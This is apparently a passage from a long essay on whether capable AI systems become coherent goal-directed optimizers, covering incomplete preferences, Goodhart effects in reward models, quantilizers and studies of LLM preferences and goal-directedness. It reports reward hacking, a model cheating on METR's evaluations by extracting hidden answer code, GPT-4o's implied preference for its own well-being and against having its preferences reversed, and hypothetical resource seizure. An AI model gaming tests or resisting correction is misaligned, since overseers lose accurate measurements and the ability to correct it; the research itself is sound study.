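The rule never forces you to act against your preferences, provided that you know in advance which trades are coming, can reason backward from the last one, and have strict preferences that don't run in circles. Suppose you have turned down A and must now choose between B, which is worse than A, and C, which is even worse than B. The rule would hurt you here by forbidding B and leaving you with C. But both B and C are worse than A, so if you had known what was coming, you would have taken A at the beginning.

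The rule does make your choices depend on the past. If you had inherited the album, you could pay $100 to exchange it for the egg without breaking the rule, but if you had swapped the egg for the album, you couldn't. It may look odd that the rule allows different choices to two people with the same possessions and tastes, but neither ends up with less than they could have had.

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales also examines the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and will therefore act as if maximizing expected utility. He concludes that the argument fails, but thinks how it fails is instructive for modeling such systems.

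A critic who commented on *There are no coherence theorems* thought the title was plainly wrong because the theorems exist and concern a kind of coherence, though this objection is mostly about wording. The critic also found completeness reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and isn't very stupid.

This challenge is fair, but not impossible to meet. Statisticians who don't trust a single set of probabilities sometimes use a range of them, and prefer one option to another only if it does better under every set in the range, which leaves their preferences incomplete. According to *Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, representations of this kind are widely used in robust Bayesian statistics. A careful machine might decide the same way.

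### Two owners and a coin

Defenders of the argument have a better reply, which concerns gains an agent misses rather than money it loses. Suppose a machine manages a warehouse for two owners, Anna and Boris, and prefers a change only if it helps one of them and doesn't hurt the other. Tomorrow a coin toss will decide which of two deals becomes available. One would earn Anna $300 and cost Boris $100, and the other would earn Boris $300 and cost Anna $100.

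| Machine's plan | Anna's average gain | Boris's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both deals | $0 | $0 |
| Accept whichever comes up | $100 | $100 |

Whichever deal comes up, the machine has no preference between accepting and refusing, so it might always refuse. But if it decides today to accept whichever deal comes up, both owners can expect to gain, so always refusing is a worse plan by the machine's own standard. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this mistake, because the machine never has to choose something worse than an option it turned down.

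The machine can avoid the mistake by committing in advance, and it will then act as if it were maximizing a weighted total of the owners' gains. More generally, suppose a machine could choose one plan for its whole future, including plans that involve tossing coins. Any plan that it couldn't improve for one owner without hurting the other would then maximize some weighted total of their gains.

This restores much of what the defenders wanted. A capable machine with incomplete preferences has a reason to plan ahead, and the more it plans, the more it will look like a maximizer. But the argument doesn't determine what it will appear to maximize. In the warehouse example, Anna's share of the total weight could be anything from a quarter to three quarters, and the machine would still accept both deals. The argument also requires that the machine care about the owners' gains, so it doesn't apply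 to a robot that just twitches.

### Where the goals would come from

Grace defends a more modest claim, that coherence arguments describe a *force* toward goal-directed behavior, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, her research group, AI Impacts, accepts Shah's logical point that coherence is compatible with any behavior at all.

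One reader of Shah's post suggested that if even part of an AI had goals, that part would tend to remove the rest. Shah thought this seemed right but noted that you couldn't prove it without assuming something about the rest of the system. The part with goals might not be able to change the other parts.

Another reader pointed out that chess programs have been superhuman for years, yet nobody has seen one shut down other programs on the same computer to get more memory. Someone else replied that this could happen by accident. Searching many lines of play uses a lot of memory, and when a computer runs out, its operating system may close another program to free up space. If the chess program is still running, it then has more memory, evaluates positions better and wins more games. A program that learns from its results could therefore learn to search wastefully at the start of each game, which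 would shut down other programs, without having any knowledge that they exist.

The story is hypothetical, but it is a problem for both sides. The program would seize resources because of a detail in how operating systems manage memory. You couldn't have predicted this from a theorem about utility, or ruled it out by observing that the program's only goals are about chess.

The argument was still going on in 2026. One defender wrote that Shah's made-up utility functions are beside the point, because almost any training process that grades an AI on later results will penalize strategies that run in circles. On this view, evolution does the same, which is why most animals behave as if they had ranked desires, and training would weed out an AI that placed a high value on trading in circles for its own sake.

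This is a good argument, but it is about training and hardly uses the theorems. One reply was that the case for dangerous AI needs two steps. It must show that the machine will care about outcomes, and then that a highly capable machine that cares about outcomes will seek things like resources and survival. Training that rewards results is a sensible reason to accept the first step, and companies already train AI systems this way. But people who go straight from "very capable" to "will seek resources and survival" skip the first step.

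Shah came to think that powerful AI systems were more likely to be goal-directed than he had believed in 2018. His view of the mathematics hadn't changed, but he had become more confident that reinforcement learning with large neural networks could lead to general intelligence, and he expected that method to be more likely than others to produce systems with goals.

Muehlhauser can avoid some of this trouble because, by his definition, a robot that only twitches has no optimization power, however much it knows. But he then has to defend the prediction that people will build machines with optimization power, not just machines with knowledge.

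## What strong optimization does to values left out of the goal

A weak machine whose goal is nearly right will often produce a nearly right result. Whether a machine with a great deal of optimization power does too depends on what is wrong with the goal.

Suppose a town has a budget of 100 and spends x on roads and y on parks. The true value of this spending is √x + √y, so each extra unit spent on either one adds less value than the one before. The town spends 25 on each and leaves 50 unspent, for a true value of 5 + 5 = 10. It then hands the budget to a machine whose goal depends only on x.

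Suppose the machine starts by putting the unspent 50 into roads. Value rises to √75 + √25, or 13.7, which is close to the best possible (14.1, from spending 50 on each). Anyone who checked on the machine at this point would be pleased. But it can still get more x by taking money from the parks. The first unit it takes lowers value by only 0.04, and the last lowers it by 0.95. Once the parks have nothing left, value is back at 10, although the machine's score has risen the whole time, from 25 to 100.

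### When the loss has no limit

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses some of them. A person gives a robot a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on that goal.

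If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute that is in its goal, and score higher.

The minimum may be bearable, as it is in the town. To prove that people can end up as badly off as you like, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions:

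- **Going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad.** (Formally, for any level of value, the possible states worth at least that much form a compact set.) Diminishing returns usually ensure this. If the town's value were simply x + y, moving money from parks to roads would never reduce it.
- **At least one missing attribute can fall far enough.** Spending on parks can't go below zero, so the town still has a value of 10. If its value were log x + log y instead, it would fall without limit as y approached zero.

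The second condition is close to what Yudkowsky assumes when he says that losing one part of human values could ruin the rest. The theorem shows what follows if that assumption is true, but it isn't evidence for the assumption.

The paper's example has a milder outcome than its theorem. A website recommends content, and its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the goal is the sum of only revenue and engagement, a perfect optimizer raises each to 7.1 and reduces diversity and well-being to zero. Total value is then 14.1, compared with a possible maximum of 20.

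Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful for real systems. It treats everything people care about as competing for resources, but achieving one good thing often helps achieve another. For example, a machine with the goal of keeping a kitchen clean will also get rid of most of the mice. The model also assumes that the robot pursues its goal as far as possible and that nobody changes the goal while it does so.

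Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing these assumptions helps. If the robot had to leave parks as they were, the town would stop at 13.7. If people could also keep changing which attributes the robot trades off, and it left all the others alone, the town would reach 14.1. But a robot can't easily protect attributes that nobody has mentioned to it. It must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and let them change its goal. A superhuman machine might do neither, since Bostrom lists keeping its final goal among the things it would have reason to do under most goals.

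### Wrong weights and missing values

A goal can also include every value but give them the wrong weights. The table shows what happens when the machine can allocate all 100 units freely.

| The machine's goal | Roads | Parks | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x + √y | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| √x + 0.5√y | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| √x + 0.1√y | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| x + 0.99y | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| x | 100 | 0 | 10 |

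If the goal counts parks at half their worth, the town loses only about 5% of the best possible value, so some mistakes in a goal do little harm. But the goal x + 0.99y gives parks almost the same weight as roads, and the machine still spends nothing on them. This goal has no diminishing returns, so spending on roads always scores slightly higher. You can't tell how much harm a mistake will do just from how small it looks.

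The goal can also include caution. Suppose the machine assigns a 50% probability to people caring about both parks and roads, and 50% to their caring only about roads. The expected true value is then √x + 0.5√y, so the machine spends 20 on parks and the town gets 13.4. This doesn't require certainty that parks matter, but the machine has to give that possibility some probability.

If the machine's score is never wrong by more than some amount, for any outcome it could bring about, then maximizing the score leads to an outcome that is worse than the best available one by at most twice that amount. (The outcome it picks may score that much too high, and the best one that much too low.) But the limit on error has to hold for *every* outcome. A score could be accurate for 999,999 outcomes in a million, and a strong optimizer might pick the remaining one because its score is far too high. A more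 capable machine can also bring about more outcomes, so a score that was safe for a weaker machine may be unsafe for it.

### Pushing a learned reward too far

Researchers can measure this effect in language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy goal, and some of its predictions are wrong.

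The standard experiment, from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human judgments are expensive. This "gold" model supplied the true scores and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. The researchers then optimized a language model against the smaller models and checked how the gold model scored the results.

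They measured how hard they had pushed by the KL divergence between the optimized language model and the original. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold scores closely followed these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, like the value of the town. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 tries, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

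Larger proxy reward models and more data gave better gold scores. A language model five times larger gained less from the optimization but didn't overoptimize more. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get a similar effect, so the paper warns against using KL divergence to compare methods. How far a machine has moved from its baseline therefore doesn't show how close it is to the peak gold score.

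Gao and colleagues suspect the fall happens because optimization leads to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep scoring longer ones higher after the extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the true score plus independent noise, both following bell curves with the same spread, half of every gain in the proxy would be a gain in the true score, and more optimization would always help.

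The experiment is limited because the gold model isn't a person. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that can.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model as an explicit proxy, and that the curve found for reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

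Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to test how much the peak rises with more data. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score that each could produce. In their theory, the KL divergence and the amount of data each limit the gain. The data limit rises only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 40%.

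The peaks fitted this formula very well, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. The evidence that more data helps slowly is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Under either formula, a given amount of information about what people want can support only a limited amount of optimization, and a stronger optimizer using the same information will go past the peak.

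Developers can collect new judgments and retrain the reward model during optimization. If Gao and colleagues' curve holds in each round, k rounds raise the final score by βd ln k compared with one round, so going from one round to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each time.

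It isn't clear whether larger models make this problem better or worse. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists evidence on both sides. Larger reward models make better proxies, but more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards.

### Rare, enormous errors

Developers commonly limit a language model's KL divergence from its original version to stop it from exploiting a reward model's mistakes. This may not work if a few of the mistakes are enormous.

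Suppose one answer in a trillion scores a million points too high because of a quirk in the reward model. A language model could give that answer once in every 100,000 replies and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by 10 although its replies would be no better, and its KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.00015 nats. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.017.

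Goodhart's law says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result about optimizing a proxy for true value. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and true value isn't, some policies get a proxy score as high as you like but are no more useful than the original model. Their KL divergence from that model, a measure of how much they differ from it, can also be as small as you like. When neither the errors nor true value is heavy-tailed and the two are independent, relaxing the limit on KL divergence keeps increasing true value.

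The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two publicly available reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for inputs with unusually high rewards, but using the best one they found 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall anyway, and Kwa and colleagues think this is because real errors depend on quality. A reward model might be accurate about excellent and terrible answers but erratic about mediocre ones. Even if it is unbiased, with errors that average out to zero at every level of quality, an extremely high score is then more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large upward error than from a superb answer, so optimizing harder for the score selects mediocre answers.

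*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and gives a heavy-tailed example in which selecting harder on the proxy pushes true value toward its minimum of zero. In the cases that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews, optimizing the proxy goes from useful to useless to harmful as the tail of the errors gets heavier relative to that of the true goal.

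The method of optimization also matters. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-n avoids the worst of this problem for a class of moderately heavy-tailed rewards. Best-of-n can only choose among the answers it samples, and at 1,024 samples per search, a one-in-a-trillion answer appears in about one search in a billion.

### How much a goal has to specify

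Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a goal must contain before a very capable machine can safely pursue it. They assume that the goal depends only on outcomes and never changes. Under their conditions, catastrophe results from the machine's competence, while random behavior is fairly harmless.

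One proposed lower limit on the information the goal must contain to produce a safe outcome is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is one divided by the chance that the machine can bring about a given outcome, because if one safe outcome is out of reach, the goal must specify another.

Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, the machine can reach any particular outcome with a chance of one in a million, and you want a safe outcome at least half the time. The goal then needs at least 9 million bits, or about a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to need far more, and suggest millions or billions of terabytes for an AI that maintains a company's software.

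The weak point is the assumption that learning about one outcome gives no information about any other. People generalize, and someone who objects to one blackout will object to the next. Marklund and colleagues extend their theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement stays huge, but only by assuming that a group is no easier to reach than a single member. A capable machine can nearly always reach a broad category such as "the power stays on", which shrinks the second factor to about one. However, the extended theorem treats everything in a category as equally good, and the power could stay on in a world that people would hate.

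They also prove that even a tiny amount of information about what people want can be useful if the machine optimizes weakly enough. For some goal and some strength of optimization, the machine does better on average than it would without any information. They call this Goldilocks' Law, but it doesn't provide a way to find the right strength.

### Choosing from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to set the strength of optimization in advance. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with the example of a machine that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative is a *quantilizer*. It starts from a baseline distribution over actions, such as what human traders do, and ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal.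 It then keeps the best fraction q and picks one of those actions at random, in proportion to their baseline probabilities.

With q = 1/1,024, a quantilizer always chooses an action in the top 1/1,024 of the baseline, so the action scores at least 10 bits on a version of Yudkowsky's measure that ranks actions. The formula for quantilization in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) implies that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline. The expected harm is therefore at most 1,024 times the baseline's. If human traders would cause a crash once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with those traders as its baseline would cause one at most about once in a million.

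This bound covers every kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to put in the goal. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes, you can trust the class of actions as a whole without trusting any single action. A maximizer has no such bound, because it might choose a disastrous action that the baseline would almost never produce.

The bound is useless when the baseline is already risky. If traders caused a crash once in a thousand decisions, multiplying by 1,024 would put the limit on the chance of a crash above 100%, which rules nothing out. The bound also gives little protection against harms that are common but mild. Suppose the town's baseline divides the 100 units between roads and parks at random, which gives an average value of 13.3. A quantilizer with the goal of more roads and q = 1/1,024 leaves the parks at most 0.1 units, almost as little as a maximizer would, and the average value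 falls to about 10.2.

Repeated choices weaken the protection further. If a disaster takes two steps and the machine quantilizes each one separately, the disaster can become 1,024², or about a million, times as likely. The bound also assumes that an action does as much harm when the machine takes it as when a person does. Selling a stock is harmless when one trader does it, but it may not be when thousands of copies of the same machine sell at the same moment.

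People may not keep q fixed, either. *Embedded Agency* describes it as a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no special reason to build its successors as quantilizers.

The bound's most serious limitation is that it restricts good actions as much as bad ones. If only one in a trillion human attempts would produce a plan that cures some disease, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 will choose that plan at most about once in a billion attempts. Making the plan likely would require a q of around one in a trillion, which would permit a trillion times the baseline's harm. Quantilizing can make a machine somewhat better than people at a fairly safe task, but it can't provide the vastly greater optimization power in Muehlhauser's argument without losing nearly all of its protection.

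## What present AI systems show

In 2012, Muehlhauser and Goertzel were discussing machines that nobody could test. Language models now handle a wide range of problems and come in many sizes, so researchers can check whether the more capable ones behave more like optimizers with a settled goal. The results are mixed, partly because researchers use "coherence" to mean different things.

### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

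The main evidence for growing coherence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed a language model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Because a model's answers can vary, they usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options. They tested five commercial models, including GPT-4o, and 18 open ones (although their appendix lists 28).

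They then looked for a utility function that would predict the answers. To allow for some randomness, they gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. Suppose the kayak's curve has an average of 1, a horse's has an average of 0, and both have a variance of one half. The difference between them then has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the function predicts that the model will pick the kayak 84% of the time.

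Such a function was better at predicting larger models' choices, tested on choices that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. Circular preferences, like those of the machine that paid to move from Oslo to Cairo to Lima and back, were also rarer in larger models. They made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models, whereas choosing by coin flip would produce them a quarter of the time. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires.

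These results all come from answers to a questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing behavior by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option to which they assigned the highest utility just over 60% of the time. Smaller models did so less often, but a true maximizer would do so every time.

Some of the consistency could have other explanations. A model that has learned how people usually rank outcomes will put falling poverty above an asteroid impact every time, much as it gets history questions right, without necessarily trying to bring about either outcome. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models grow more alike as the models become more capable, and they suspect overlapping training data is the reason. They still think the models do more than repeat their data, because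 the models seem to use their utilities when answering open questions.

The format also tends to make models' preferences look complete. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't leave two outcomes unranked, so an even split between its answers could mean either indifference or one of Thornley's preferential gaps. Slightly improving one option, as with the egg and the wedding album, would help distinguish the two.

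The goals implied by the fitted utilities are mixed. Larger models gave lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI had coercive power over people. But GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. This is what we would expect from Bostrom's argument about keeping a final goal, though Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that present models actively resist being changed.

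The preferences were not hard to change through training, at least in a small model. Mazeika and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, using about 10,000 questions. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### When "no preference" is allowed

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o, using the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again favored some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, the model chose "no preference" for every pair.

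Both results can be accurate. Someone who says she doesn't mind whether she has tea or coffee may still pick tea seven times out of ten when made to choose. Khan and colleagues conclude that the way a question is asked largely produces the answer, so it is a mistake to treat the answer as evidence of deep biases. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly, and they regard the forced choices as more revealing.

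Neither study shows which answer predicts what a model would do, because neither had a model allocate anything. This matters because a system that divides scarce medicine between countries can't answer "no preference", so a slight lean could have real effects. The neutral answer also isn't clear evidence of indifference, since a company would want its chatbot to say it has no preference about the value of human lives.

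Khan and colleagues found instability elsewhere too. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and either reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its wording. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. The models also rated pairs of cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons first had a large effect on the ratings when the letters differed in short-term or long-term outlook (0.77 on the researchers' scale), but almost none when they differed in attitude to hierarchy (0.015).

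Khan and colleagues' findings seem to contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, but both could hold if a model's rankings are stable for very different outcomes and unstable for similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabeled the options and placed the questions inside long software transcripts. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. But these tests compared whole lists of outcomes, and a list that ranges from asteroid impacts to free kayaks will keep roughly the same order even if many close choices are reversed. Khan and colleagues asked about matters on which whole countries disagree, where close choices are common.

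If so, the fitted utility function summarizes a model's broad leanings well but predicts its finely balanced decisions poorly. The retest covered only one of Mazeika and colleagues' findings, in one model, and averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. Khan and colleagues accept that models may have stable preferences in some narrower settings.

### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google Brain, suggested that "the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be," which he called the hot mess theory. He reasoned that acting only in pursuit of one goal is an extremely strong constraint, and that it should be harder for a more intelligent system to satisfy because such a system is more complex.

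Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organizations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Anthropic describes the respondents as experts, while Jakub, who wrote a set of notes on the essay, says Sohl-Dickstein sent the survey to his friends. Either way, the survey measures opinions, and people may notice more of the contradictions in creatures whose lives they understand.

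Jakub's main objection is that the question should be how much influence a system has on its surroundings. A participant in a later discussion pointed out that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, yet it is far more capable. Its departments sometimes work against each other, but that doesn't make today's Google any safer for a rival to face.

### Consistently wrong or just inconsistent

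In 2026 Sohl-Dickstein and others tried to replace opinions with measurements. The method, from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, is to give a model the same task many times and split its errors into two parts. *Bias* is how far its average result is from the right one. *Variance* is how much its results scatter around their own average. When you measure error by squaring distances, the two add up exactly:

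error = bias² + variance

Suppose three driverless taxis are each meant to stop at the airport terminal door. Each makes four trips, and you record how many meters past the door it stops, with a minus sign if it stops short.

| Taxi | Stopping points | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0% |
| Second | 1, 7, 1, 7 | 16 | 9 | 25 | 36% |
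| Third | 5, −5, 5, −5 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 100% |

The total error is the same for all three taxis, but the first behaves as though it were aiming for a different door. If you blocked its path, it might drive around you and stop at the same wrong place. The third taxi has no consistent stopping place. A machine that skillfully pursued the wrong goal would make errors like the first taxi's, so the difference between consistent and inconsistent errors matters to Muehlhauser's argument. Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence" and ask how it changes as models improve.

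The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about the models' attitudes, such as their attitude to their own survival. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula based on KL divergence instead of squared distances. Other versions gave similar results.

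The clearest finding is that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was about the same, but the longer attempts were substantially less consistent.

The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a simple optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right target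 sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. If you averaged nine independent trips by the second taxi, the variance of the average would be 1 instead of 9, and variance would cause only about 6% of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues saw the same pattern when they averaged o4-mini's answers. They add that averaging is usually impractical for an AI acting in the world, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

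They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

### What the share leaves out

A reply on an AI safety forum, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't depend on how many errors there are. Suppose a model's bias² falls from 80 to 2 and its variance from 20 to 8. Both have improved, but error-incoherence has risen from 20% to 80%. A superintelligence that almost never failed could therefore have very high error-incoherence. A broken program that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent, because its answers never vary.

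The critique also argues that the results on model size support the opposite conclusion, since coherence stayed the same or rose with size in most of the experiments. Bias can come from inability as well as from a wrong goal. The smallest networks in the imitation experiment consistently missed the lowest point, presumably because they were unable to find it rather than because they had a different goal.

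A co-author of the paper agreed with some of this, replying that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and that parts of the writing overstated what it implied for superintelligence. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term "incoherence" in the version listed by the ICLR conference and "error-incoherence" in the later version.

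The finding about length holds despite these objections, but its relevance to danger depends on whether errors cancel out. Suppose 100 copies of a model advise customers, and each copy's advice is biased one unit toward its owner's products, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 units. In a single conversation, variance accounts for 96% of the mean squared error, so the bias is hard to see. When the advice is averaged over all 100 copies, variance accounts for only 20% if the random errors are independent, and customers as a group are steered toward the owner's products. Random errors are more dangerous where a single mistake can cause serious harm, as in running a power station.

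Hägele and colleagues also argue that only a tiny fraction of all possible systems act as optimizers of a fixed goal, so we shouldn't expect AIs to do so without considerable effort. According to the critique, the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, yet companies have built those. Reasoning from the fraction of possible systems is the same mistake as judging an AI's likely goals by picking a mind at random. Companies are putting considerable effort into building systems that can stay with a difficult task for a long time, because customers will pay for them.

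In the discussion below the critique, one participant tried to separate two ideas that both sides call coherence. The first is how well a mind coordinates its parts compared with how well it could. The second is how much it can coordinate at all. A baby can do few things, and nearly all of them help it get fed or sleep. An adult leaves far more opportunities unused but can organize a wedding. The participant thinks that the first kind of coherence may well fall as minds grow, and that people's projects needn't add up to one grand project. This accepts much of what Goertzel says about minds, but the participant doesn't agree that it makes them safer and thinks advanced AI would be extremely dangerous anyway.

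### Ability that goes unused

A model may be able to reach a goal but not try to. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a tendency to use available resources and abilities toward a given goal. This differs from the formal measures that score how well a goal predicts behavior, because a weak system can get a perfect score by using the abilities it has to the full.

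In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so a careful builder measures several times. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates heights when that is its only job. From this they calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build, and they compare that with the height expected from choosing blocks at random. If random choice gives a 15-centimeter tower, the model should be able to build an 18-centimeter one, and it builds a 17-centimeter one, its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67.

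"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. No model was clearly making full use of its abilities on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

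More capable models weren't reliably more goal-directed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across the tasks, including one in which a tower collapsed and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests that goal-directedness is a distinct trait, at least among these eight models.

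The test results support critics who say you can't infer a machine's behavior from its abilities. But the tests cover only goals stated in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, for example, and it might serve that goal very well by skipping measurements. Everitt and colleagues compare this to a person who balances doing a task against saving energy.

The tests also used a toy world, with at most five blocks in the main tasks. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept making up the results of their own actions. Everitt and colleagues warn that developers could train models directly for a high score and have many incentives to do so. The low scores of 2025 may therefore reflect what companies had trained their models to do by then.

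Separating effort from ability remains difficult. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the skill. The agent in that study coped well with instrumental goals and with changes that left a task equally hard, but irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behavior, which you wouldn't expect in a system that pursued its goal reliably.

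### Whose goal the score measures

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. METR uses a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time, not how long the AI can keep running. A model that finishes half of the tasks that take a person four hours has a four-hour horizon, however quickly it works.

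METR ran into trouble because the model often cheated, meaning that it exploited faults in the test or used methods the task ruled out. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. The estimate depended mostly on what to do with those attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
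|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, GPT-5.6 is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 by the usual rule. If cheating counts as success, it can do tasks that would take a person nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results, and other evidence suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

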